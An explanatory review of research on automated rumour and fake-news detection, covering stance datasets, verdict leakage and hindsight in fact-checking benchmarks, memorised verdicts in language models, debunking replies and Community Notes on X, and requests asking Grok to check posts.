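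*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,516 pairs of posts and replies about rumours in nine languages, with posts linked to 2,156 fact-checked claims. The language model Gemma2-9B had the highest macro F1 on this dataset, 0.527, compared with 0.474 for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. On RumourEval 2019, the smaller model did better, scoring 0.539 to Gemma2-9B's 0.351. A good score on one set of rumour replies evidently doesn't reliably predict performance on another, even when the labels have the same definitions.

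Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. The annotators for *SCRum-9* gave the same first-choice label only about half the time, even though they saw both the post and the reply. That figure probably understates their agreement, because a third annotator joined only when the first two disagreed. But annotators added a second possible stance to 26% of their annotations, and counting those alternatives as correct raised Gemma2-9B's macro F1 from 0.527 to 0.626.

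Language models can also rely on shortcuts when judging stance. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes earlier findings that a model's stance judgements follow the emotional tone of the text and the model's bias for or against the target. A model could therefore mistake an angry reply that accepts a claim for a denial.

Mistakes about stance can lead to a wrong verdict. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) examines one such case, a false rumour about the final distress call from the cockpit of Germanwings flight 4U9525. The system labelled the rumour true. In its explanations, the language model had treated users who were looking for evidence as supporters of the claim.

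## Do fact-checking models also ignore the claim when they read retrieved evidence?

Some fact-checking models that read web documents instead of replies do well without seeing the claim, because the documents often repeat or hint at someone else's verdict. A language model may also have learned from its training text whether the claim turned out to be true, in which case it doesn't need the evidence either.

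### Search results without the claim

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) used 13,581 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. They entered each claim into Google and kept the top ten snippets, the short extracts shown in search results. They removed any snippet from the site that had supplied the claim and its label.

They trained three kinds of model: a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that uses word counts, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence), and BERT. Each kind was trained on claims alone, evidence alone, or both.

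| Macro F1 | PolitiFact, claim | PolitiFact, evidence | PolitiFact, both | Snopes, claim | Snopes, evidence | Snopes, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

PolitiFact has six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true", so random guessing would score about 0.17. The best model on PolitiFact was a BERT model given the evidence without the claim. For the random forest and the LSTM, adding the claim to the evidence made almost no difference.

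Snopes is a partial exception. Micro F1, which counts every claim equally instead of every label, was highest for all three kinds of model when they had both the claim and the evidence. For BERT, it was 0.556 with both and 0.531 with evidence alone. But this is weak evidence of reasoning. On Snopes, 64.3% of claims are labelled "false", so always answering "false" would give a micro F1 of 0.643 under the usual definition, higher than any of these models scored.

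Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both the claim and the evidence are not learning to reason. But their evidence-only scores, like the replies-only scores on Weibo, show how well a model can do with one input, not which input a model given both relies on. When the researchers removed evidence snippets one by one from the models given both inputs, the random forest and the LSTM quickly got worse, while BERT barely changed. BERT seems to have relied mostly on the claim.

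In principle, evidence alone can't settle whether a claim is true. Hansen and colleagues point out that the same documents could serve as evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", so a model that reads only the documents must get one of them wrong. In practice, searching for the two claims would probably return different pages, and a model can learn which kinds of pages tend to accompany false claims. Its verdicts would then depend on the search results, and a change to the search engine could change them.

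### How the evidence gives away the verdict

Removing the site that checked a claim doesn't remove every copy of the verdict. Other fact-checkers may cover the same claim, and ordinary pages repeat what they found. For example, Hansen and colleagues drew their claims from a larger dataset, MultiFC, which includes the false claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group. The evidence for that claim includes a Pinterest snippet that calls the story fake news.

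Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured how common such leaks are. They took the snippets for 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC and searched them for web addresses of fact-checking sites and words such as "hoax" and "debunk". The search flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of the claims.

They then checked the method by hand. In a sample of 100 flagged claims, 97 had at least one leaked snippet. In a sample of 100 claims that the search had not flagged, 32 did. If both samples are representative, about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence.

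To find out whether models use the leaks, the researchers trained BERT on the titles and text of the snippets, without the claims. They tested it twice on the same claims, once with only the leaked snippets and once with only the other snippets. The table also includes another BERT model that was given only the claims.

| Dataset and measure | Leaked snippets | Other snippets | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
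| PolitiFact, accuracy | 57.6% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| PolitiFact, macro F1 | 0.585 | 0.259 | 0.295 |
| Snopes, accuracy | 71.9% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| Snopes, macro F1 | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.298 |

On PolitiFact, accuracy fell by more than half without the leaked snippets. This is good evidence that the model relied on them, because only the snippets changed. On Snopes, the leaks mainly made the model answer "false" more often, which was the correct label for 353 of the 481 claims. That raised accuracy but not macro F1. Always answering "false" would have been slightly more accurate than any of the models.

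Glockner and colleagues also trained a version that read both the claim and the evidence. On PolitiFact claims with leaks, adding the claim left macro F1 unchanged at 0.597. On claims without detected leaks, it raised macro F1 from 0.221 to 0.256. The claim helped slightly when the evidence didn't reveal the verdict, but both scores on those claims are poor.

### Fact-checking or "gut-checking"?

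Besides verdict words, models may also respond to the emotional tone and style of the evidence. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in another paper titled *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected this and called it "gut-checking". As an example of evidence that looks reputable but is irrelevant, they gave the search results for the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear.

They altered the text in several ways before training BERT. In some versions, they deleted common words such as "the", or kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. In others, they added information about tone by scoring the text for eight emotions, such as anger and fear. For each version, they measured how much macro F1 changed when they added the claim to the evidence.

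| Change to the input | Snopes, macro F1 with both | Snopes, effect of adding the claim | PolitiFact, macro F1 with both | PolitiFact, effect of adding the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Keep only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
| Delete common words | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Both of these deletions | 0.312 | +0.012 | 0.290 | −0.003 |
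| Add emotion intensities | 0.344 | +0.038 | 0.318 | −0.015 |

Several of these changes made the claim useful on Snopes, but none did on PolitiFact. One reason may be that the deletions leave in nouns, adjectives and verbs, including "hoax", "false" and "debunk". Leaks are also more common on PolitiFact, where Glockner and colleagues detected them for 78% of the test claims, compared with 48% on Snopes.

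Kelk and colleagues take it as a sign of reasoning when a model does better with the claim, but the model could also be using the claim's wording as a shortcut. They also count the emotion scores as progress towards reasoning, which is odd because those scores give the model more information about tone. The macro F1 scores are low in any case. The paper describes merging the labels into true, mixed and false, and guessing among those three would give a macro F1 of about 0.3.

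### Evidence published after the claim

A document can reveal the outcome without containing a fact-checker's verdict. In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. In May 2021, it allowed them again because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory had begun to attract serious attention. A system that checks one of the April 2020 posts today can read everything published since.

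In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much this helps on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. They looked for each page's publication date in its address and metadata. If they found none, they used the date of an archived copy, which shows only that the page existed by then. They asked Qwen3-14B, a language model with no training on the task, to judge each claim using up to five pieces of evidence, first with evidence from any date and then with only evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

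| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Without any evidence, the model reached 75.3%, so the 6.3-point gap is large compared with the total gain from evidence. But much of the gap isn't due to hindsight, because the date filter left no evidence for 54% of the claims. For those claims, the comparison was between some evidence and none.

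Lu and Setiawan describe the 3.1 points as strict hindsight, because both conditions had evidence for those claims. They treat the figure as an upper bound, since the filter also discards older pages whose dates they couldn't recover. Only 7.7% of the evidence in the unfiltered condition had a reliable date after the claim, while about 60% had no usable date. The 3.1 points apply to fewer than half of the claims, so they account for only about 1.4 of the overall 6.3 points.

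On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, the same comparison gave a gap of 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports that, to prevent leaks, the dataset's creators excluded more than 150 fact-checking domains and restricted their searches to pages published before the claim. About 91% of the retrieved evidence passed Lu and Setiawan's date filter, and 70% of the claims had the same evidence in both conditions. Because the evidence contained so little hindsight, the result doesn't show whether the model would exploit it if more were available.

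### Verdicts from memory

Dating the evidence doesn't help if the model already knows the outcome. Lu and Setiawan tested for this by giving 2,554 AVeriTeC claims to Qwen3-14B without evidence, then replacing names, places and dates with placeholders. When "American rapper Kanye West is running for President" became a statement that an unnamed rapper was running for president of an unnamed country, the model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

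| Qwen3-14B, no evidence | Original claims | Masked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Recall of supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall of refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Accuracy fell by only about three points, because the model misclassified many more true claims but correctly classified more false ones. About 68% of the claims are false, so a model that always answered "refuted" would match Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the masked claims.

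Masking also removes information needed to check a claim properly. To separate this effect from that of memory, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. Its recall of supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 after masking. Like Qwen3-14B, the newer model phi-4 had lower recall after masking, down from 0.277 to 0.039.

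Masking lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence by 0.279 on true claims and 0.089 on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence rose by about 0.09 on both. A general drift towards one answer should affect true and false claims about equally, so Qwen3-14B's uneven drop supports the memory explanation. However, GPT-2-XL is a poor control because it was right on only 60.6% of the original claims and may have learned too little for names to help. A more capable model could use a name to judge whether a claim is plausible without having memorised the outcome.

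In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on memory. They asked models to give a verdict and cite the supporting sentences, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that depends on its evidence should usually switch to "not enough information".

On FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, and GPT-4o-mini kept 45%. A Llama model with ordinary training on the task kept 89%. Some of the retained accuracy is legitimate, because another sentence in the document may support the same verdict. The trained model's training data also included only supported and refuted claims, so it was never trained to answer "not enough information".

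To fix this, Deng and colleagues train the model on each claim twice, once with the full document and once without the supporting sentences, when the correct answer is "not enough information". After this training, Llama kept only about 1% of its accuracy when they deleted the sentences it had cited. With the full evidence, its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 96.2% after ordinary training. The gap was larger on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims that neither version had trained on, where accuracy was 74.9% compared with 84.5%.

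Retrieved documents can change a model's verdict, though. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave Llama models the same claims with and without retrieved documents. On AVeriTeC, the documents raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.0% to 70.8%. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media claims with scientific abstracts, they lowered it from 53.9% to 34.5%. Many of the ClimateCheck documents were a poor match for the claims.

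A simple word-based classifier given only the ClimateCheck claims reached 60.2% accuracy, higher than both Llama results and the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. A fact-checking system may therefore do well using only the evidence or only the claim, depending on the dataset.

### Do verdict filters remove honest evidence?

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RAEGNet*, combine dated evidence with a filter for verdict wording. Their detector links a news post to pieces of evidence that support or contradict it. They collect the evidence in four steps:

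1. Search a fixed list of websites for the text of the post and keep the top ten snippets.
2. Sort the snippets by whether they appeared before or after the post.
3. Discard fact-checking pages and snippets with verdict wording, such as "fake news" or "debunked".
4. Have a language model discard verdicts expressed in other words, including official denials that settle the claim on their own.

The table shows how much evidence survived and how accurate the detector was. SSS is a dataset that the researchers assembled from six others.

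| Dataset | Earlier evidence kept | Later evidence kept | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, earlier evidence | Accuracy, all kept evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo-21 | 4,094 of 8,193 | 4,247 of 9,894 | 90.7% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Fakeddit | 6,757 of 11,727 | 4,618 of 13,791 | 88.6% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| SSS | 8,606 of 18,526 | 6,551 of 21,718 | 81.6% | 83.7% | 84.3% |

With these filters, later evidence added less than one point. Most of the accuracy came from the post's own text and image. Shen and colleagues don't report results with unfiltered evidence or with evidence alone, so it is unclear how much the verdict wording would have helped or whether the detector compares the evidence with the claim.

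The filters probably remove a lot of evidence that doesn't leak a verdict. They discarded 42% to 54% of the snippets dated before the post. A page can contain a verdict on a later post only if the same claim was already circulating or the recorded date is wrong. Resurfaced rumours seem unlikely to account for half of the earlier evidence. The list of verdict words includes "true" and "false", which appear in many unrelated sentences. Reviewers found no leaks in the evidence that the filters kept, but the paper doesn't describe a check of the discarded evidence.

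Some discarded verdicts are also primary evidence, such as an agent's statement that reports of an actor's death are false. Shen and colleagues agree that official statements and investigation results are valuable in real use. They remove complete verdicts to test whether a model can compare and weigh evidence. Removing these verdicts is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a working tool.

Without such statements, a system may find little evidence. Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or didn't support it. For example, one claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a denial in advance, so the fact-checkers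 refuted the assumption behind it, that the vaccines used an oil from shark livers. For many new claims, a system restricted to earlier documents should answer "not enough information".

Word filters can also miss leaks. In April 2018, a fact-checker refuted a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. A report of the actual birth a week later reveals that the claim was false without saying so. Glockner and colleagues count this report as leaked because it contains information that didn't exist when the claim was checked. A later report on the same incident can still be acceptable if it doesn't draw on the fact-check or on new developments.

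The right filter therefore depends on the purpose. A test of early detection should exclude everything published after the claim but keep earlier denials, whatever words they contain. A tool for old claims can use existing fact-checks, provided it matches each one to the right claim. For the claim that Cadbury chocolate eggs contained HIV-positive blood, the evidence in MultiFC included a snippet about infected oranges from Libya. A model that reads only the evidence could label the egg claim false because of a verdict about the oranges, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

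## How well do debunking replies identify false posts?

On X, formerly Twitter, nearly every post that gets a public correction first gets a reply disputing it with reasons or evidence. But most busy posts that never get a correction also get such a reply. Debunking replies are useful as evidence that a post is false only to the extent that these two rates differ.

### Replies that come before the official note

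In Community Notes, X's correction system, volunteers write short notes about posts and mark each post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people whose past ratings differ agree that it is helpful. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) inspected the scoring code and found that it blocks every note that marks a post "not misleading", even if raters find the note helpful. A post without a displayed note may therefore be accurate, or it may be false and contributors either wrote no note or didn't agree on one.

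In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether replies could give an earlier warning than Community Notes. They analysed 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 posts with displayed notes, mostly from 2023 or earlier. They counted a reply as a fact-checking comment if it challenged the post and gave a specific reason or evidence, such as a link, a contradiction or a sign that someone had altered a picture.

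This definition leaves out insults, bare slogans such as "fake news!" and general questions such as "really?", so the X study can't show how well that wording identifies false posts. Mu and colleagues found these kinds of words under false rumours on Weibo.

Even with written criteria, people found the distinction difficult. Eight student annotators reached a kappa of only 0.43 on their first 100 replies, and 0.61 on the full set of 500 after discussing their disagreements. Claude 4.5 agreed most closely with the students, so the researchers had it label another 50,000 replies and used those labels to train E5, a much smaller language model. E5 reached 91% accuracy on 100 test replies, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 85%, because only 15 of the replies were fact-checking comments.

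E5 found the first fact-checking comment a median of 0.1 hours (six minutes) after the post appeared. Contributors took a median of 9.7 hours to write the first note, and the comment came before the note on 99.4% of posts.

The researchers also used a stricter count, limited to fact-checking comments that linked to a fact-checking site, and found them under only 359 of the 1,841 posts. About half of these comments came before the first note. Many good corrections contain no such link, so this count is a lower bound.

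### What a single comment is worth

Zhang and colleagues also ran E5 on two comparison groups of 100 posts each, half from April 2023 and half from April 2026. Posts in one group had notes that X never displayed, and posts in the other had neither notes nor note requests.

| | Note displayed | Note never displayed | No note or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,225,260 | 98,675 | 95,024 |
| Posts with a fact-checking comment within two hours | 99.3% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
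| Mean number of such comments after 9.7 hours | 70 | 13 | 9 |
| Median number after 9.7 hours | 15.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of all replies | 15.1% | 20.1% | 1.5% |

Neither 88.1% nor 79.4% of 100 posts is a whole number, so the researchers must have left some posts out. The 79.4% figure would fit 77 out of 97 posts, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Suppose that 5% of posts are misleading. Out of 10,000 posts, 500 would be misleading, and about 497 of those would get a fact-checking comment within two hours. So would about 7,540 of the other 9,500. The probability that a post with at least one such comment is misleading would be:

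(0.05 × 0.993) / (0.05 × 0.993 + 0.95 × 0.794) ≈ 0.062

The comment would raise the probability from 5% to about 6%. This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 5% is illustrative. If 20% of posts were misleading, the comment would raise the probability to 24%.
- Posts with displayed notes stand in for all misleading posts. In fact they are the ones that contributors noticed and managed to agree on.
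- Posts without notes stand in for accurate ones. Some are surely misleading, but if 5% of them were, the answer would still be about 6%.
- The posts attract as many replies as those in the study, where each group averaged more than 900 per post.

Under the same assumptions, the absence of a fact-checking comment would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability that a post is false from 5% to about 0.2%. But this applies only to busy posts, because a false post that nobody answers has no fact-checking comments either.

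### How detector errors add up

E5's accuracy and its average recall over the two classes imply that it found about 79% of the fact-checking comments in the test set and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other replies. That is a small error rate for a single reply, but a post needs only one flagged reply to count. If each ordinary reply has a probability e of being a false alarm, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among n replies is

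1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 7%, ten replies have about a 50% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The six-minute median may therefore partly measure how soon E5 made its first mistake.

The 7% can't apply to the posts without notes, because E5 flagged only 1.5% of their replies in total. Perhaps those threads contain fewer arguments that resemble fact-checking. But if half of the flagged replies were errors, e would be about 0.7%, and a post with 100 replies would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. With 200 replies, the chance would be 75%. Errors could account for many of the hits on ordinary posts. A more exact estimate isn't possible because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many replies arrived within two hours or how accurate E5 was on the comparison groups.

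E5 detects the form of a correction without checking whether the correction is true, so even a perfect detector would flag some replies that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the comments to decide which posts to review first, not to decide whether a post is false.

### Counts, shares and popularity

Counting the fact-checking comments gives more information than checking whether a post has any. After 9.7 hours, posts with displayed notes had a mean of 70 such comments, about eight times the mean for posts without notes. The median was only four times as high, because a few posts with very many comments raise the mean.

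A rule based on comment counts could still raise many false alarms. Flagging posts with at least 16 comments would catch about half of the posts with displayed notes. If 5% of all posts are misleading and the rule catches half of them, at least half of the flagged posts would be misleading only if no more than 2.6% of the other posts reached 16 comments. The posts without notes had a median of 4 comments but a mean of 9, so some had far more than 4, and probably more than 2.6% would reach 16.

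The number of fact-checking comments also depends heavily on a post's popularity. Across the posts with displayed notes, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate at which replies arrived, partly because fact-checking comments are themselves replies. The share of replies that were fact-checking comments had a correlation of only −0.13 with popularity, which makes it a better candidate for a warning signal.

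That share was about ten times as high on posts with displayed notes as on posts without notes. If someone drew one reply at random and it was a fact-checking comment, the 5% probability would rise to about 35%. The increase in the earlier calculation was much smaller because almost any busy post will have at least one such comment. The 35% is a rough guide, since the shares pool all replies in each group, which gives the busiest posts the most weight.

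However, the share was highest, at 20.1%, on posts whose notes X never displayed. If the share measured falsity, and if contributors were usually right about which notes deserved display, it should have been highest on posts with displayed notes. A simpler explanation is that the share measures dispute. At least one person thought each post with a note, displayed or not, needed a correction, while nobody had even asked for one in the third group. The posts with undisplayed notes weren't necessarily accurate, as raters may have split along political lines over a correct note.

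Other results from the study suggest that people comment more when a post is easy to answer. Among otherwise similar posts, Zhang and colleagues found about 40% more fact-checking comments on those with images or video, about 20% more when the note said that context was missing, and about 17% fewer when the note identified a factual error. They suggest that adding context is easier than checking a firm factual claim. The number of corrections may therefore be a poor guide to how seriously wrong a post is.

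### Do people doubt false claims more than true ones?

The posts without notes are an easy comparison group, because many of them probably contain nothing to dispute. A harder test would compare true and false claims that all seemed suspicious enough for someone to check.

In *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information*, Jiang, Metzger and colleagues (2020) measured belief and disbelief in 2.6 million Facebook, Twitter and YouTube comments on 5,303 claims that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated. Two of the researchers had collected the comments for a 2018 study, in which they found that words such as "fake" and "dumbest" appeared at different rates depending on how accurate the claim was. But such words don't reliably show whether an individual comment expresses disbelief. For example, one person expressed disbelief in a claim about wildfires just by asking what kind of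 forest management could prevent them.

The researchers trained a language model on 6,809 hand-labelled tweets to recognise belief and disbelief, including disbelief expressed without reasons. They then used it to estimate belief and disbelief in comments posted before the fact-check appeared.

| Rating of the claim | Comments expressing disbelief | Comments expressing belief |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12% | 26% |
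| Mixed | 14% | 21% |
| False | 15% | 20% |

As expected, disbelieving comments made up a larger share of the comments under false claims than under true ones, but the difference was small. A single disbelieving comment would raise the probability that a claim is false from 5% to about 6%, the same as in the example from X. Even under false claims, believing comments outnumbered disbelieving ones.

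True and false claims may differ more in how much disbelief they draw than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues set the model's threshold so that false alarms and misses would cancel out on their labelled tweets, 35% of which expressed disbelief. When disbelief is rarer, the model has more ordinary comments to misclassify, so false alarms outnumber misses. If its error rates were the same on the larger dataset, the actual share of disbelieving comments would be closer to 3% for true claims and 7% for false ones. A single disbelieving comment would then raise the probability that a claim is false from 5% to about 11%.

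The share of disbelieving comments also varied widely between claims, from 0% to 62% among the 18 claims in the labelled sample. The researchers suggest that partisanship leads people to doubt claims from the other side, whether or not the claims are true. If so, disbelief may depend more on who made a claim and who replied than on whether it was true.

Disbelief in replies to false claims rose by 5 percentage points after a fact-check appeared, more than the 3-point gap between true and false claims beforehand. The fact-check may have changed people's minds or drawn different people to the thread. Either way, some denials in a full thread repeat a verdict already published by someone else.

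### Support comes first

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) found a similar change in 330 threads from an early part of the PHEME data, covering nine news events. Journalists marked the tweet that settled each rumour where they could find one. The researchers then compared tweets supporting a rumour with tweets denying it or asking for more information, before and after that tweet.

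Before a rumour was settled, people tended to support it whether it later proved true or false. True rumours got slightly more support, and the difference was statistically significant. The size of the gap is unclear because the researchers define their measure as a share of tweets but report a negative value for one group. Denials and questions outweighed support only after someone had shown a rumour to be false.

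The median true rumour was settled in about two hours, while the median false one took more than 14 hours. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that adding up users' judgements may not be enough to tell whether an unverified rumour is true.

Denials distinguished false rumours from true ones much better in the 2010 data from Mendoza and colleagues, where they were common for false rumours and very rare for true ones. But those data cover only 14 rumours, and they don't separate tweets posted before a rumour was settled from those posted after. The later studies suggest that such a clear difference is not typical.

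An experiment provides some support for trusting denials. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 150 Australian students 20 claims formatted as tweets, half of them true. The students judged whether each claim was true and chose whether to comment. They tended to judge posts false more often than true, yet were more reluctant to dispute a post than to endorse one. Their disputes were correct more often than their endorsements. The researchers had predicted this because wrongly accusing someone of spreading a falsehood can damage the accuser's reputation.

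The students' reliability depends partly on how many of the claims are false. If commenters disputed 30% of false posts and 10% of true ones, 75% of their disputes would be correct when half of the posts were false, as in the experiment. On a platform where only 5% of posts were false, 14% of their disputes would be correct.

People who comment may also differ from people who stay silent. Vithanage and colleagues cite a study of comments about raw milk in which people with false beliefs were more likely to post, and a study on COVID-19 in which people with false beliefs were more likely to dispute what others said.

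### False posts that nobody debunks

The 99.4% figure from X describes posts that had attracted enough attention to get a note. *This is Fake News* (Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues, 2022) started with false posts instead, whether or not anyone had replied to them. It used 10,190 tweets about COVID-19 that experts or fact-checking organisations had labelled false, and 333,470 that linked to websites with a record of publishing misinformation.

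| | Labelled false | Linked to a suspect site |
|---|---|---|
| Got at least one direct reply | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| Got at least one debunking reply | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Debunking share of all direct replies | 47.6% | 32.7% |

The researchers defined debunking replies more broadly than Zhang and colleagues, including slogans, insults and demands to retract. Even so, only about 15% of the tweets labelled false got a debunking reply, mainly because most got no replies at all. Of those that did, 69% had at least one debunking reply.

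The second group is less reliable because a suspect site can publish accurate stories, so some of those tweets were probably true. The study also has no group of true tweets, so it doesn't show how often people "debunk" accurate information about COVID-19. Without that rate, readers can't use the 47.6% to judge how much to trust a debunking reply.

Miyazaki and colleagues found that debunking replies came a median of 5.7 hours after the tweet, compared with 3.6 hours for other replies. This is consistent with the six-minute figure from X, which covers only the earliest flagged reply to each post. The 5.7-hour median covers all debunking replies, most of which were not the first.

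The people who debunked most often were strongly partisan. The researchers mapped who followed whom among the 1,644 most active debunkers and found two large clusters, one conservative (50%) and one liberal (41%). Tweets about a Wuhan laboratory were among the most likely to attract debunking, while tweets about infections around the world were among the least. The laboratory theory later gained serious attention, so some of those replies may reflect what people considered absurd at the time. A classifier trained on debunking replies would learn which subjects provoke a dispute as well as which posts are false.

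### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many users now reply to a post by asking a chatbot to check it, usually Grok, the AI assistant built into X. *@Grok Is This True?* reports 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These replies express doubt without giving a reason, like the "really?" that Zhang and colleagues excluded.

Wack and Warren collected a random tenth of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and judged 51.4% of them true. Someone who assumed that all of these posts were false would have been wrong slightly more than half the time, by Grok's judgement. Some users ask the question just to mock the poster, but excluding requests that seemed insincere raised the share judged true only to 53.2%.

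Any individual Grok verdict may be wrong. In a sample of 600 requests, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it couldn't resolve. Wack and Warren also cite a comparison on 188 posts in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. Even so, Grok would have to be badly biased towards "true" for nearly all of the questioned posts to be false.

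A missing note is weak evidence that a post is true. Only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote to defend posts in the sample as accurate, even though raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes calling a post misleading. A dataset labeled by displayed notes would miss most of the false posts and have no confirmed true ones.

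Requests to Grok may still help in choosing which posts to check. If 5% of all posts are false but nearly half of the questioned ones are, questioned posts are false about ten times as often as posts overall. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most*, which introduces a public tracker of these requests, similarly says that many requests under a post suggest viral misinformation or simply a newsworthy claim.

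The number of requests to Grok may add little to identifying false posts, though. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about between March and May 2025. Among posts that users asked Grok to verify, 10% had a note of any kind and 2.2% had a displayed one. After accounting for the type of request and the post's popularity, topic and author, the study found no link between the number of requests and whether a post got a displayed note. Requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after it appeared, much later than the first fact-checking comments in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

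## What happens before the replies arrive?

A detector that relies on replies has to wait for them, and the post keeps spreading in the meantime. If a detector runs at time t, the share of false posts' views that it can prevent is roughly

(share of false posts it catches at time t) × (share of views still to come at time t)

Suppose one detector catches 70% of false posts after an hour, when 60% of their views are still to come, so it could prevent 42% of the views. Another catches 90% after a day, when 10% of the views remain, so it could prevent 9%. A benchmark that supplies the whole collected thread would rank the second detector higher.

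Waiting for replies doesn't help with many posts. Most of the false COVID-19 tweets that Miyazaki and colleagues studied never got a direct reply. Informative replies are also rare. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) filtered about 777,000 comments from three datasets to keep those that interpreted the news or showed signs of checking it, and only about 4% passed. If such comments were spread evenly, about 64% of posts would have none in their first ten comments.

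### Replies written after the verdict

The long threads in Weibo 16 suggest that a thread downloaded months later can include replies that repeat an official ruling. In the data from X, Zhang and colleagues found 1,740 fact-checking comments that linked to a fact-checking site. Of these, 356 (20.5%) came at or after the time X first displayed a note on the post, so the commenters could have read the note first.

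Few comments contain such links, and the first correction on a busy post often arrives within minutes. Even so, late comments can inflate a detector's score in a test of early detection.

A realistic test at time t would give the detector the source post and only the replies posted by then. The training posts should also be older than the test posts, and any language model that supplies extra text should have no information about later events. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study by Karnam and colleagues that evaluates detectors in time order, so they never receive future social context.

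### Accuracy as replies accumulate

FauxWard, a system by Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), classifies a post using only its comments. It looks for posts whose image and caption together mislead, such as an appeal for donations during an Australian bushfire that used a real photo from a 2013 fire. The system represents the comments as a graph of who replied to whom. It describes each comment by its words, sentiment and likes, and by counts of links, question marks, words such as "fake" and "photoshop", and similar features. A graph network then combines the comments into one vector and classifies it.

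With all the collected comments, FauxWard reached 75.4% accuracy on Reddit and 71.1% on Twitter. These scores are consistent with test sets of only 69 and 128 posts, so the margins of error are about ten and eight percentage points. Shang and colleagues also ran tests using only the comments made within a set time after the post appeared, from one hour to five days. Performance rose as this window grew, and FauxWard beat the other systems even at one hour.

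Comments helped people too. Three annotators judged 70 of the posts without looking anything up. Their majority verdict was right 38.6% of the time without the comments and 61.4% with them, compared with 75.7% for FauxWard.

Some of FauxWard's accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the posts. On Reddit, the fact-checked posts had an average of 292 comments and the comparison posts had 142. The comparison posts came from the same forums on the same days. On Twitter, the averages were about 2,570 and 767. A graph network could use the size of a discussion as a cue without learning anything from what people wrote.

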